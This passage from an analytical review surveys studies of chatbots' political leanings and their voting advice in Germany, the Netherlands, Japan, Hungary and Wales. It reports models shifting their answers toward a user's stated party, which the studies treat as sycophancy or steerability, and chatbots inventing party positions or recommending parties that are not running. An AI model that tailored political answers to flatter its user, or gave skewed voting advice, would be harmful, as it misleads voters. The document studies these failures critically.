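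Chen and colleagues then repeated the test with the same motions, but this time the instruction attributed each one to each party in that parliament in turn. A party's index is the change in the share of motions the model supports when that party's name is attached. If a model supports 60 of 100 motions with no name attached and 45 of the same motions when they are attributed to the PVV, the PVV's index is −15.

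Adding a right-wing party's name lowered support in most models, most consistently in GPT-4o mini, which showed the effect in all three countries. Left-wing names raised support, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. Some models' shifts had little to do with left and right. Llama 2 became more favourable when almost any party was named, and Mistral-7B became less favourable toward nearly all Norwegian parties.

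This experiment is closer to voting advice than a bare questionnaire is, because a chatbot that compares parties has their names in its input. The Wahl-O-Mat's formula gives a position the same points whichever party holds it. A name can carry information, since a vaguely worded motion on asylum may well mean something different coming from the PVV. But that would explain only part of the drop, which appears across thousands of motions on every subject.

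### Leaning and accommodation

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Batzner and colleagues tried to separate a built-in leaning from sycophancy by giving the models the personal details of leading German politicians. In one version, the user claimed to be the politician ("I am", followed by the name and party). In the other, the instruction gave the model that identity ("You are"). A shift in the answers could be sycophancy in the first version but not in the second, where the model is playing the politician's role.

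Both versions moved the answers toward the politician's party, and by nearly the same amount. With a CDU/CSU politician, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by more than 24 points in GPT-4o, more than 12 in Command R+ and just over 2 in Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the original leaning remained. Even with the identity of the AfD's group leader, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP than with the AfD.

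Because the two versions had similar effects, Batzner and colleagues call the behavior "persona-based steerability" rather than sycophancy. Their caution about motives is reasonable, though similar results can have different causes. The distinction matters little to a voter who gets different answers because she mentioned her party.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave American political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On 500 questions that divide the parties, the models' answers were closer to those of Democratic voters than Republican ones 70–77% of the time. When the user began with "As a conservative Republican", the figure dropped to between 14% and 43%. Introducing the user as a progressive Democrat had a smaller effect, raising the figure from 70–77% to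 85–93%.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the lopsidedness to the models already assuming that a bare questionnaire comes from someone on the left. When asked who the questioner probably was, the models nearly always named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, as the two researchers acknowledge, and part of the asymmetry may arise because scores that start at 75% have more room to fall than to rise. The main result doesn't depend on the explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean is real under the usual test conditions, but a questionnaire given without information about the user is a poor guide to the answers a conservative voter will get.

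### Newer models and real referendums

The most thorough replication on 2026 models is a Swiss study, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), which compared 66 models' answers to smartvote's questionnaire with those of 184 members of the National Council. As in earlier studies, the models clustered left of the parliament's average, and neither their country of origin nor their release date made a detectable difference.

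Barmettler then asked flagship models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, to vote in 48 federal referendums held since March 2021. He gave them the official summary and compared their votes with the parties' recommendations. Eight models answered often enough to analyse. On smartvote, they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. A model's position on smartvote did not predict its direction in the referendums, although with only eight models, only a very strong link could have been detected.

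Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models agree with progressive principles but answer more cautiously when a proposal has concrete drawbacks. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both models rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But he used the short summaries because they most resemble smartvote's questions, so the summaries and the questions differ too little in concreteness to support his explanation.

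The shift to the centre could also come from memorised results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referendums, and the results may have been in its training data. Barmettler argues that memorisation could not account for the shift, but a model that reproduces results will agree most with the parties that usually win, and those are likely to be the centrist ones. He found no clear drop for referendums held after a model's release, though there were only about eight such votes per model.

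The choice of task makes a still larger difference for Grok. Fratzscher (2026), in *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, asked five chatbots to forecast how different governments would affect the economy and society. SuperGrok 4.1 rated an AfD government the most effective on nearly half the indicators for the state of Saxony-Anhalt, while ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Copilot and DeepSeek never did. The Grok models that Kurtulus and Kruspe and Barmettler tested leaned left on questionnaires. The versions differ, so the task may not be the whole reason, but a Wahl-O-Mat score would not have predicted Fratzscher's result.

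### From a model's opinions to its advice

A language model's own answers to a party questionnaire do not establish which party it will recommend to a voter with other views. It could in principle advise that voter correctly, just as a person who votes Green can read a StemWijzer table and tell a conservative which party suits him. Danish researchers tested chatbots' recommendations directly by building fictitious voters from the answers that real candidates had given in Altinget's test and asking the chatbots to recommend a party to each.

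The models' own answers had put them near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, but they disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the centrist Moderates and the Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never named the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. The models seem to have matched voters to parties poorly, since the voters' views came from politicians, presumably including some from those three parties. A general lean to the left does not explain why they recommended the Liberal Alliance so often. Atkinson and Saproza found a similar mismatch in Germany, where Gemini recommended the AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching rule did and hardly ever named Die Linke.

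Open questions produce another pattern. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, which covers older chatbots, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity mostly left out Die Linke and the BSW when describing the parties' positions, but covered the AfD and the CDU equally. GPT-4o had agreed with Die Linke more than 70% of the time on the Wahl-O-Mat statements, so a model can evidently agree with a party and still omit it from answers to open questions.

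Batzner and colleagues defend the three fixed answers because the parties had to use them too, but they want future tests to include long conversations. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues accept that bare questions give unstable results, so they add real people's survey answers to the prompt as examples. This makes the scores steadier and comparisons between models fairer, but the scores still describe a model's answers, not its recommendations.

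A model's own political leaning probably influences its advice most when the voter reveals little. When Democracy Reporting International asked which party someone worried about climate change should vote for, ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity showed a marked preference for the Greens and the SPD. The organisation classed those replies as partisan. However, a matching rule that used only climate statements might well have put the Greens first too. Whether one agrees with the classification therefore depends on whether one thinks a chatbot with so little information should name the closest party on that issue or ask what else the voter cares about.

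## The Dutch data protection authority's tests with invented voters

The Danish test with fictitious voters was a profile test, in which researchers describe a voter to a chatbot, ask whom that voter should choose, and check the answer. The best-known profile test came from the Dutch data protection authority, which published results for ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat on 21 October 2025, eight days before the country's parliamentary election. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that in over 56% of cases the chatbots put first either the PVV, Geert Wilders' far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour.

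### Why a privacy regulator tested chatbots

The authority ran the test as coordinator of the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. The test had little to do with privacy because the voters were invented. One of the authority's departments reports regularly on how algorithms and AI affect fundamental rights. The interior ministry's memo *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026) confirms that the authority ran the test in this role and that it had not done so at any earlier election.

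The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives its reasons in one of its regular reports, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). Journalists had described people asking chatbots how to vote and getting slanted, random or wrong answers, and several studies had found political bias in the models. More people were also using chatbots for information, and 11% of 18- to 34-year-olds used them for news, compared with 5% of the whole population.

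### What the first test did and found

The authority used statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas to create voter profiles that matched particular parties. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked for the top three parties, and compared the answers with the party each profile was based on. For a voter modelled on the CDA, the Christian democrats, the chatbots should therefore have ranked the CDA first.

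Sources differ on the number of profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 for each party in parliament, or 3,000 for the 15 parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. Both could be right if the authority made 100 profiles per party from each of the two tools, though that is a guess.

The PVV took 30% of first places and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). For one chatbot, unnamed in the press release, the two parties together took more than 80%. If all four chatbots count equally in the average, the two parties' combined share must have averaged a little under half across the other three, so the result does not come from a single outlier.

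The liberal D66, the Socialist Party, the right-wing liberal VVD and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. Four parties almost never did: the CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK, which campaigns mainly for voters with a migration background. According to the authority, this was true even when the input exactly matched one of these parties' views. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report that the chatbots named JA21, a fairly new right-wing party, unexpectedly often considering how little media coverage it had received.

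The headline figures count only the chatbots' first choices, although the authority asked for three parties. A chatbot that ranked the CDA second for a CDA voter is counted as a miss, just like one that left the party out, even though its advice was much more useful. Al Jazeera writes that the chatbots "almost never suggested" the CDA and DENK, which may mean that these parties were also missing from the second and third choices.

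### How often the two parties should have come first

How excessive a share of 56% is in a parliament of 15 parties depends on who the invented voters were. GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* shows that Reuters compared the share with opinion polls. A stricter comparison would use the voter profiles. If every party had the same number of profiles, each should have come first for one fifteenth of them.

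| | PVV | GroenLinks-PvdA | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profiles, if equal for all 15 parties | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Share of the vote in opinion polls | 20% | 16% | 36% |
| Share of the chatbots' first places | 30% | 25% | over 56% |

The first row is the right baseline for this test because the authority did not draw its voters in proportion to the polls. Against that baseline, the two parties came first more than four times as often as they should have. Even if the chatbots placed every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA voter correctly, those voters account for only 13.3 of the 56 percentage points. The other 43 or so must come from profiles modelled on other parties. Those profiles made up 86.7% of the total, so about half of them got the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA as their first recommendation. For the chatbot with more than 80%, the same calculation gives over three-quarters.

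The 56% does not estimate the share of real users a chatbot would send to the two parties, because a real electorate contains far more PVV voters than SGP voters. If users divided as the polls did and the chatbots made the same errors with all of them, the two parties would get the 36% of users who support them plus about half of the remaining 64%, or roughly two-thirds of all recommendations. The share of users given wrong advice would fall from about 43% to about 31%, because the two favoured parties would be the right answer more often.

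These calculations assume that the party behind a profile is its best match. This is true if the profile contains all of the party's answers, because no other party can then score higher under any ordinary matching rule. But a party gives each tool only one set of answers, so the 200 profiles per party must either repeat or vary in some way, such as by using a different selection of statements each time.

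A profile built from a selection of statements can fit two parties equally well. Suppose two left-wing parties agree on 25 of 30 statements. If a profile contains five statements picked at random, there is a 37% chance that the parties agree on all five. With ten statements, the chance is 11%. In those cases, a chatbot that names the larger party has not made a mistake.

Overlap of this kind could explain some of the GroenLinks-PvdA recommendations for voters modelled on the Party for the Animals. It is much less likely to explain the results for the CDA, which shares fewer positions with either of the two favoured parties. The authority's statement about exact matches also suggests that the chatbots failed even when the profile identified one party. The recommendations are too concentrated on those two parties for the test's design to be the main cause, although the exact error rate depends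 on how much each profile revealed.

### Why the recommendations pile up

The chatbots mostly assigned left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and right-wing conservative ones to the PVV, and they almost never recommended parties in the centre. The authority calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect". Joost van der Burgt, the project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot seems to pick a party on the correct side of the spectrum that looks like "a safe choice", and can fail to distinguish parties with similar views.

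A small preference is enough to produce a large effect of this kind. Suppose a model gives every right-wing profile a 40% probability of belonging to the PVV, 25% to JA21, 20% to the VVD and 15% to the BBB. If it always names the most likely party, the PVV gets all the recommendations and the BBB gets none, despite its 15% probability each time. A chatbot that compared every answer with every party's position, as StemWijzer does, would need the positions of 15 parties on some 30 statements, or about 450 positions. In the German tests described earlier, models were least accurate about the positions of the big centrist parties, which would fit how rarely the Dutch centre parties were recommended.

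Party size alone does not explain the pattern. The chatbots hardly ever put the CDA first, although it was close behind the leaders in the polls (AFP, *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog*, The Jakarta Post, 2025). They often named JA21, a small party. Perhaps the chatbots favour parties with a simple and distinctive reputation, but the authority's results cannot confirm this.

The models' own opinions explain even less. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models' votes on Dutch motions were furthest from those of parties such as the PVV, yet the chatbots in the authority's test recommended the PVV more often than any other party. The authority said that the chatbots were not deliberately biased and attributed their shortcomings to the way they work. In the Danish test, chatbots recommended several parties too often, including the centrist Moderates, so the Dutch result does not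 show that chatbots neglect the centre everywhere.

### Settings, wording and benchmark

Without web search, a chatbot may know only a party's previous programme, so it matters whether the tested chatbots could search. The authority says the advice draws on unverifiable training data and on information from the internet that may be wrong or outdated, but this doesn't establish whether search was on during the tests. Because the researchers tested four chatbots with thousands of profiles, they presumably sent their questions by program through the developers' interfaces. Search is often off there unless the tester turns it on, and the hidden instructions can differ from those in the consumer app. If the researchers used these interfaces, someone using the app might have got different advice.

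According to the press release, the same two parties came up regardless of the user's question or command, which suggests that the result did not depend on a single wording. But the request for a top three required a ranking even from a chatbot that might otherwise have called several parties equally suitable or asked which issues mattered most. Real users also rarely paste in a list of answers to policy statements. They write a few sentences, perhaps mention how they voted last time, and continue the conversation.

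The choice of benchmark is less of a problem here than in tests with real voters, because an invented voter who holds all of a party's positions has that party as the only best match in either tool. *Hulp bij de stemhulp*, a Utrecht University leaflet for voters, says that each voting advice application picks its own themes and that these overlap only slightly, which partly explains why the tools can give different advice. StemWijzer and Kieskompas may therefore disagree about a real voter's best match, and a chatbot that agrees with one of them can hardly be called wrong.

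Such voters should also be the easiest to advise. Most real voters agree with one party on housing and another on immigration, and their best and second-best matches can be very close. A chatbot that fails with a textbook CDA supporter will probably not do better with someone who is torn between the CDA and D66. But an error matters less for the second voter, because either party would serve them fairly well.

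### The warning and the proposed remedy

The authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and asked providers to prevent such use. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said that voters might unknowingly get advice to choose a party that doesn't suit them best, and that this affected the integrity of free and fair elections. Van der Burgt wanted a safeguard like the one that already makes chatbots decline to help make improvised weapons.

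The providers had accepted at least part of this aim before the test. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported in February that the providers had announced measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but that these measures often did not work. The interior ministry began talks with the large providers after the first test.

The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) endorsed the warning. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University who studies chatbots as an addition to voting advice applications, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that asking ChatGPT for the best party just before voting was "a hard no", but he saw a possible use for AI in teaching people about the political landscape. The authority also acknowledges that chatbots can make election information more accessible.

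The authority objects to chatbots giving voting advice because the advice is distorted and because nobody can trace how the chatbot arrived at it. Better models could remove the distortion, and the makers of all four chatbots have released newer models since October 2025. The second objection would apply even to a chatbot that matched voters to parties perfectly. It has some merit, but outsiders can check a chatbot's advice without understanding its inner workings, as the authority did in its own test.

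Like the agency behind the Wahl-O-Mat, the authority says that the older tools inform voters and do not advise them. That is hard to reconcile with its test, which treated a chatbot's top three parties as advice and judged it by how well they fitted the invented voter. The chatbots did the same job as the older tools and did it less well. Their poor performance is a good reason to warn voters, but it does not show that chatbots should refuse the job even if they become good at it.

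The test also did not measure any effect on voters. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, became the largest party on 29 October. *Veelstemming*, a public report from the Dutch national election study (NKO), found that 40% of voters decided in the last few days or on election day, and that D66 did well among them. This result does not rule out an influence on some voters, since D66 might have won by more without chatbots. But Verdier's claim about the integrity of elections depends on how many people ask chatbots for voting advice and how many follow it, which a test with invented voters cannot measure.

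### The second test and local parties

The authority repeated its warning in February 2026 for the municipal elections of 18 March. It was due to present a second report to the interior minister on 12 March, according to Ministerie van BZK. The main finding, according to a headline from the same day on NL Times' *voting aid* page, is that chatbots ignore local parties. These parties run in a single municipality, often without a national counterpart, and many do well there.

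The most detailed account is *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, published by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email and cloud storage. It reports that the authority tested Claude along with the four earlier chatbots, and that less than 1% of the recommendations mentioned a specific local party. The chatbots tended to recommend well-known national parties instead, such as the VVD, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA. In several cases they also invented a party's position or stated the opposite of what its manifesto said.

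The 1% figure is best read as "hardly ever". The NL Times headline supports the general finding but not the figure, and Beeble is a weak source for it. Beeble's comparison table rates two chatbots "low" and three "very low" at recognising local parties, but defines only "low", as under 1%. It also grades each chatbot's accuracy on policy without giving numbers.

Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret without the prompts and the source of the voter profiles. A chatbot cannot identify the local parties on the ballot without the voter's municipality, so it should request the municipality if the prompt omits it. If the authority again modelled its voters on national parties, a local party would rarely be the right answer, and a share near zero would be unsurprising. The same share would mean that the chatbots failed almost completely if the authority used the answers of local parties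 and named the municipality.

The second reading is plausible, because local parties are difficult for a language model. The Netherlands has more than 300 municipalities, and a party that exists in only one of them appears rarely in the training text. Web search should help more than in a national election, provided that the party has put its programme online. Pushing a chatbot to name local parties without such documents could make its advice less accurate. Keus.nl, an AI voting aid that its maker took offline before the municipal elections, had drawn complaints for showing voters parties that did not exist.

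## Tests with invented voters in Japan, Hungary and Wales

The Dutch authority gave chatbots whole sets of party positions, so it could count errors but could not tell which details of a profile had led a chatbot to a party. To find that out, a tester has to change one detail at a time. Miyazaki and Hall (2026) did this for *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* in the week before Japan's Lower House election of 8 February 2026.

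### One opinion at a time

Japanese voters fill some Lower House seats by choosing a party rather than a candidate, and eleven parties competed for those votes. This part of the election is well suited to testing voting advice because voters have little reason to vote tactically. The prime minister had called the election at such short notice that the parties published their programmes only days before the vote, and Japanese media reported that voters were turning to chatbots.

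Each prompt, written in Japanese, introduced the voter as a man or a woman from an urban or rural part of one of eleven regions. It instructed the model to search the web and choose one of the eleven parties. In most prompts, the voter also named their most important policy issue and gave an opinion on it in a few short sentences. Miyazaki and Hall wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion on each of 12 issues. A control condition in which the voter gave no opinion brought the total to 25 policy conditions.

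The researchers gave each model all 1,100 combinations (2 × 2 × 11 × 25) once a day for seven days. They used GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched posts on X. Technical faults limited GPT-4o Mini to five days, so the total was 36,300 prompts.

Each opinion appears equally often among men and women, city and country residents, and voters from each region. So if a model names the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's conservative governing party, more often to voters who want to amend the constitution than to voters with no stated opinion, the difference must be due to the opinion or to chance.

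Miyazaki and Hall report that policy opinions moved recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points and demographic details by 0.5 to 7.0. Support for amending the constitution, for example, raised the LDP's share by 50 to 68 points, depending on the model. Women got the LDP 0.5 to 7.0 points less often than men with the same opinions. Some results fall outside these ranges. Some opinions hardly affected the two main parties' shares, and GPT-4o Mini named the LDP 9 points more often to voters in one region than to voters in Tokyo. But the order of magnitude is right, which is reassuring because a voting aid should respond to a voter's opinions far more than to her sex or address.

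### Ties that go to one party

The models' choice of party for left-wing voters was less reassuring. The table shows by how many percentage points each opinion raised the Japanese Communist Party's share, compared with the control condition. The second column shows how many parties at least leaned towards that opinion in a questionnaire by the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*.

| Voter's opinion | Parties on that side | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
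|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 8 | 33.8 | 84.7 | 88.3 | 97.7 | 99.7 |
| Keep the constitution as it is | 3 | 54.4 | 65.8 | 37.3 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| Phase out nuclear power | 5 | 74.6 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 90.5 | 66.9 |
| Allow separate surnames | 6 | 9.2 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Cooperate with China | 4 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 41.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| End the consumption tax on food | 10 | 5.1 | −7.3 | 5.8 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

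A ban on corporate donations is the clearest case. Seven parties, from the Communists to the far-right Sanseito, gave the newspaper the strongest answer in favour. A matching rule based only on this opinion would rank all seven equally, and choosing among them at random would give each about 14% of the recommendations. Both versions of Grok recommended the Communist Party to practically all the invented voters who held this opinion.

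The Communist Party does want the ban, so none of those recommendations is wrong in itself, but the models erred by recommending it almost every time when other parties held the same position. Miyazaki and Hall note that wherever the Communists take a left-leaning position, at least one other party holds an identical one, most often the Social Democratic Party and frequently the left-populist Reiwa Shinsengumi. Two models made a worse error on China. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended the Communist Party much more often to voters who wanted cooperation, although the party had answered "neither" when asked about closer relations.

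The pattern has exceptions. The Communist Party gained almost no recommendations from the consumption tax issue, although it wants to cut the tax permanently or abolish it. The models also mostly did not recommend the party to voters who wanted more foreign workers, and GPT-5 Mini recommended the LDP to most of them.

### From the Communist Party to its website

Miyazaki and Hall reach their explanation partly by ruling out three others. If the models simply favoured the Communist Party, they would name it to voters who give no opinion. But four of the five did so in less than 2% of cases, and GPT-5 Mini did so in 7.3%. The two Grok versions and GPT-4o Mini named the LDP to between 41% and 50% of these voters. Policy matching alone cannot explain the result, because other parties match equally well. One company's tuning is not a sufficient explanation either, because models from OpenAI, Google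 and xAI all converge on the same party.

The researchers then looked at the web pages the models cited. The Communist Party's site was the second most cited for GPT-5 Mini and the web-only Grok, and the third most cited for the other Grok. In 42% of GPT-5 Mini's replies, party sites were the largest group of sources. Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the Communist Party keeping its whole site open, including its daily newspaper *Shimbun Akahata*, while major Japanese news organisations block the programs that collect pages for AI companies.

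In a separate experiment, the models sorted 30 web addresses into news media and public relations, 100 times each with search on and off. They almost always classed national newspapers and broadcasters as news. They often classed *Akahata* as news too, understandably, since it has a masthead, signed editorials and ordinary news stories. A model that treats it as independent journalism may give its account of the parties more weight than it would give a campaign leaflet.

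Each step is plausible, but two of the study's results count against the conclusion. The Grok versions cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source and also showed the largest shifts to the Communist Party on donations and the constitution. If citing party material were the main cause, GPT-5 Mini should have shown the strongest effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never cited anything, so its sources are unknown.

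On 11 March, Miyazaki and Hall also repeated the test on four of the models with and without web search. Without search, the link between left-leaning opinions and the Communist Party was much weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, as the explanation predicts, but it was as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

Six days later, they tested four of the most capable models then available. With search, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist Party's share by 56 points in GPT-5.4, 46 in Grok 4.20 and 43 in Claude Opus 4.6. Without search, the figures were 60, 40 and 42. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured the party when it could search, but declined to answer nearly every prompt when it could not. These numbers are rough because each model was given only 100 prompts per setting, four of them in the control condition, and by then the web pages included the election result. Still,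 these newer and stronger models showed the same pattern, and three of the four showed it even without search.

The pages a model finds while answering therefore cannot be the whole cause. In their supplementary material, Miyazaki and Hall call the pattern "a structural feature of these models", which is hard to reconcile with their abstract, where they attribute it to the information environment. Both descriptions could be right if the party's open website also ends up in the training text, because its material could then influence a model before anyone asks it a question. Miyazaki and Hall do not test this explanation.

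It also does not rule out some simpler explanations. The prompt always listed the parties in the same order, with the Communists ahead of Reiwa and the Social Democrats, and language models can be sensitive to order. The Communist Party may also be the one most often linked with defending the constitution in text about Japan. Or the sentences used to express left-leaning opinions may have sounded like Communist campaign material. Miyazaki and Hall answer the concern about wording by pointing out that all the models got the same prompts, so wording cannot explain why the models differ, but it could still help explain why they converged on one party.

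The two versions of Grok provide better evidence that sources matter, because they are the same model with different material to search. Adding X changed no party's share by more than 2 points across all voters, but it changed shares much more among voters with certain opinions. When Grok could also search X, the Communist Party's share fell from 92% to 67% among opponents of nuclear power and rose from 30% to 46% among voters who wanted separate surnames. These percentages are the sum of each effect and the share in the control condition.

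### How uneven sources skew advice

A chatbot can favour a party even if it has no political leaning. Suppose parties A, B and C all want to close nuclear power stations, and a voter who cares only about this issue asks which to vote for. The chatbot's search returns ten relevant pages, six about A, three about B and one about C. If the model recommends each party in proportion to the number of pages about it, it will recommend A to 60% of such voters and C to 10%. If it picks the party whose position it can document best, it will recommend A to all of them. In both cases the model reports every position correctly, and it would recommend B and C as often as A if they had published as much.

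A voting advice application removes this advantage because its formula does not depend on how much a party has published. A questionnaire test of the model's own answers would not detect the problem.

Copyright policy may unintentionally add to the imbalance. In 2025, Japan's association of newspaper publishers called on AI companies to respect the files that websites use to state which programs may collect their pages. Miyazaki and Hall accept the publishers' interest but warn that if newspapers disappear from chatbots' searches, party sites and social media will make up more of what remains. Parties would then have a good reason to publish large amounts of text for chatbots to find. This would not be obviously unfair, because parties have always competed for attention and an open archive is useful to voters. But how much a party publishes is irrelevant to whether it shares a voter's opinion.

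A shortage of material has the opposite effect. Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* attributes the Dutch chatbots' neglect of local parties to this shortage. Chatbots can also neglect a new national party for this reason, even when it is about to win.

### A winning party that ChatGPT left out

Before the Hungarian election of 12 April 2026, the Berlin-based Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz had governed for sixteen years, and its main challenger was Péter Magyar's Tisza. Liberties got the parties' positions from the makers of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, and used them to write five sets of beliefs, each exactly matching one of the five parties with a national list.

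The researchers wrote two prompts that presented each set of views as a voter's own. One asked whom to vote for, and the other asked how closely, as a percentage, the views matched each party. They ran every combination ten times in each chatbot on 23 and 24 March, collecting 200 replies. Each run used a clean browser session and a Hungarian internet connection, which was closer to ordinary use than the test in Japan, where the prompts went through the developers' APIs.

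Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report published five days before the vote, covers only the Fidesz and Tisza profiles. The table shows the replies to the request for advice, ten per row.

| Chatbot and profile | Put the matching party first | Mentioned Tisza | Included parties not running |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza voter | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz voter | 50% | 10% | 90% |
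| Gemini, Tisza voter | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini, Fidesz voter | 100% | 50% | 90% |

In half of its replies to the Tisza voter, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match. Polls consistently put this small party below the 5% it needed to enter parliament. *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* (Arning, 2026) points out that a Tisza supporter who followed that advice might have wasted their vote. ChatGPT also mentioned Momentum, which was not running.

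Requests for percentages produced a similar gap. ChatGPT scored Fidesz and DK in 90% of its replies but never scored Tisza. Gemini scored Tisza in 90% of its replies, but it scored Momentum every time and sometimes put nearly all the opposition parties at the same distance from a Fidesz voter. The scores also varied between replies. For the same Fidesz profile, ChatGPT put the match with the socialist MSZP at 25–35% in one reply and 60–70% in another. Both chatbots often began by saying they could not calculate an exact match, then gave figures.

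Liberties published the full study on 21 July, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). By then, Tisza had defeated Fidesz and won two-thirds of the seats. In April, ChatGPT had never put Tisza first for a Tisza voter. In the July study, it failed to recommend the party in 90% of cases, according to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*. Marton (2026), in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*, gives the same result as one success in ten attempts. The April and July results therefore differ by a single reply, which the researchers may have classified differently on a second reading.

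The July accounts are also broader. GMX reports that 96% of the two chatbots' replies mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot, close to the 95% average in the April table. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, written for Liberties, Simon says that the study does not claim the errors affected the result, and that she is concerned about a closer election. Arning wrote in April that the chatbots ended up favouring the ruling party, though he saw no sign of intent.

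That description fits Gemini, which gave plain advice only to the Fidesz voter, better than it fits ChatGPT. Liberties writes that both chatbots consistently recognised Fidesz profiles, but ChatGPT did so in only five replies out of ten. If it put Tisza first once, as in the July figure, a gap of five to one or wider would arise by chance about 14% of the time if ChatGPT recognised both kinds of voter equally well. The missing percentages are stronger evidence against ChatGPT, because chance can hardly explain why it gave a party no score in any of its replies.

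The most likely cause is outdated information about Hungarian politics. In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, a commentary in the daily *Népszava*, Rónay (2026) argues that the models had about fifteen years of government communication, news and analysis about Fidesz to learn from, and far less about Tisza, which rose quickly after 2024. ChatGPT named Momentum and MSZP in Tisza's place, which supports this explanation because both parties belong to the earlier opposition. Gemini mentioned Tisza to most Tisza voters but seldom matched their views to the party, so it evidently had information that the party existed but little about its programme.

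Crowding among the opposition parties may have contributed. A voter with Fidesz's views has few alternatives, while a voter with Tisza's views may agree with several opposition parties on many questions. DK is an older party in the same crowded part of the spectrum, so its profile can help separate the two causes. If the chatbots recognised DK voters easily, crowding could not be the main reason they missed Tisza.

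Liberties also criticises the chatbots for treating all issues as equally important and for leaving out tactical voting and local candidates. A good adviser would have mentioned the 5% threshold before recommending DK. But the prompts didn't say which issues mattered most to the voter or give a constituency, and voting advice applications leave out tactics too, so these criticisms are weaker than the criticism that the chatbots failed to find the matching party.

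### Three voters in Wales

BBC Wales ran a test closer to a normal conversation before the May 2026 election to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Its journalists had developed six fictional voters with the National Centre for Social Research to represent different types of Welsh voter. For Summer's article *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, they posed as three of these voters and asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok whom to vote for, who the local candidates were and how the voting system worked.

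Some chatbots at first declined to name a party, but after follow-up questions all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. For two voters, Siân and David, the chatbots generally made similar suggestions, in line with the beliefs the researchers had given these characters.

The third, Lauren, was a floating voter who did not follow politics closely. The chatbots were told only that she drove a heavy goods vehicle, was single, rented a flat and worried about the cost of living and the National Health Service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, and Grok suggested Reform UK, the right-wing populist party. Summer takes this as evidence that advice can vary greatly between chatbots. That may be true, but Lauren has no benchmark match because she names two concerns and gives no opinion on either. Every party promises to look after the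 health service, so it would have been more useful to ask her what she wanted done about it.

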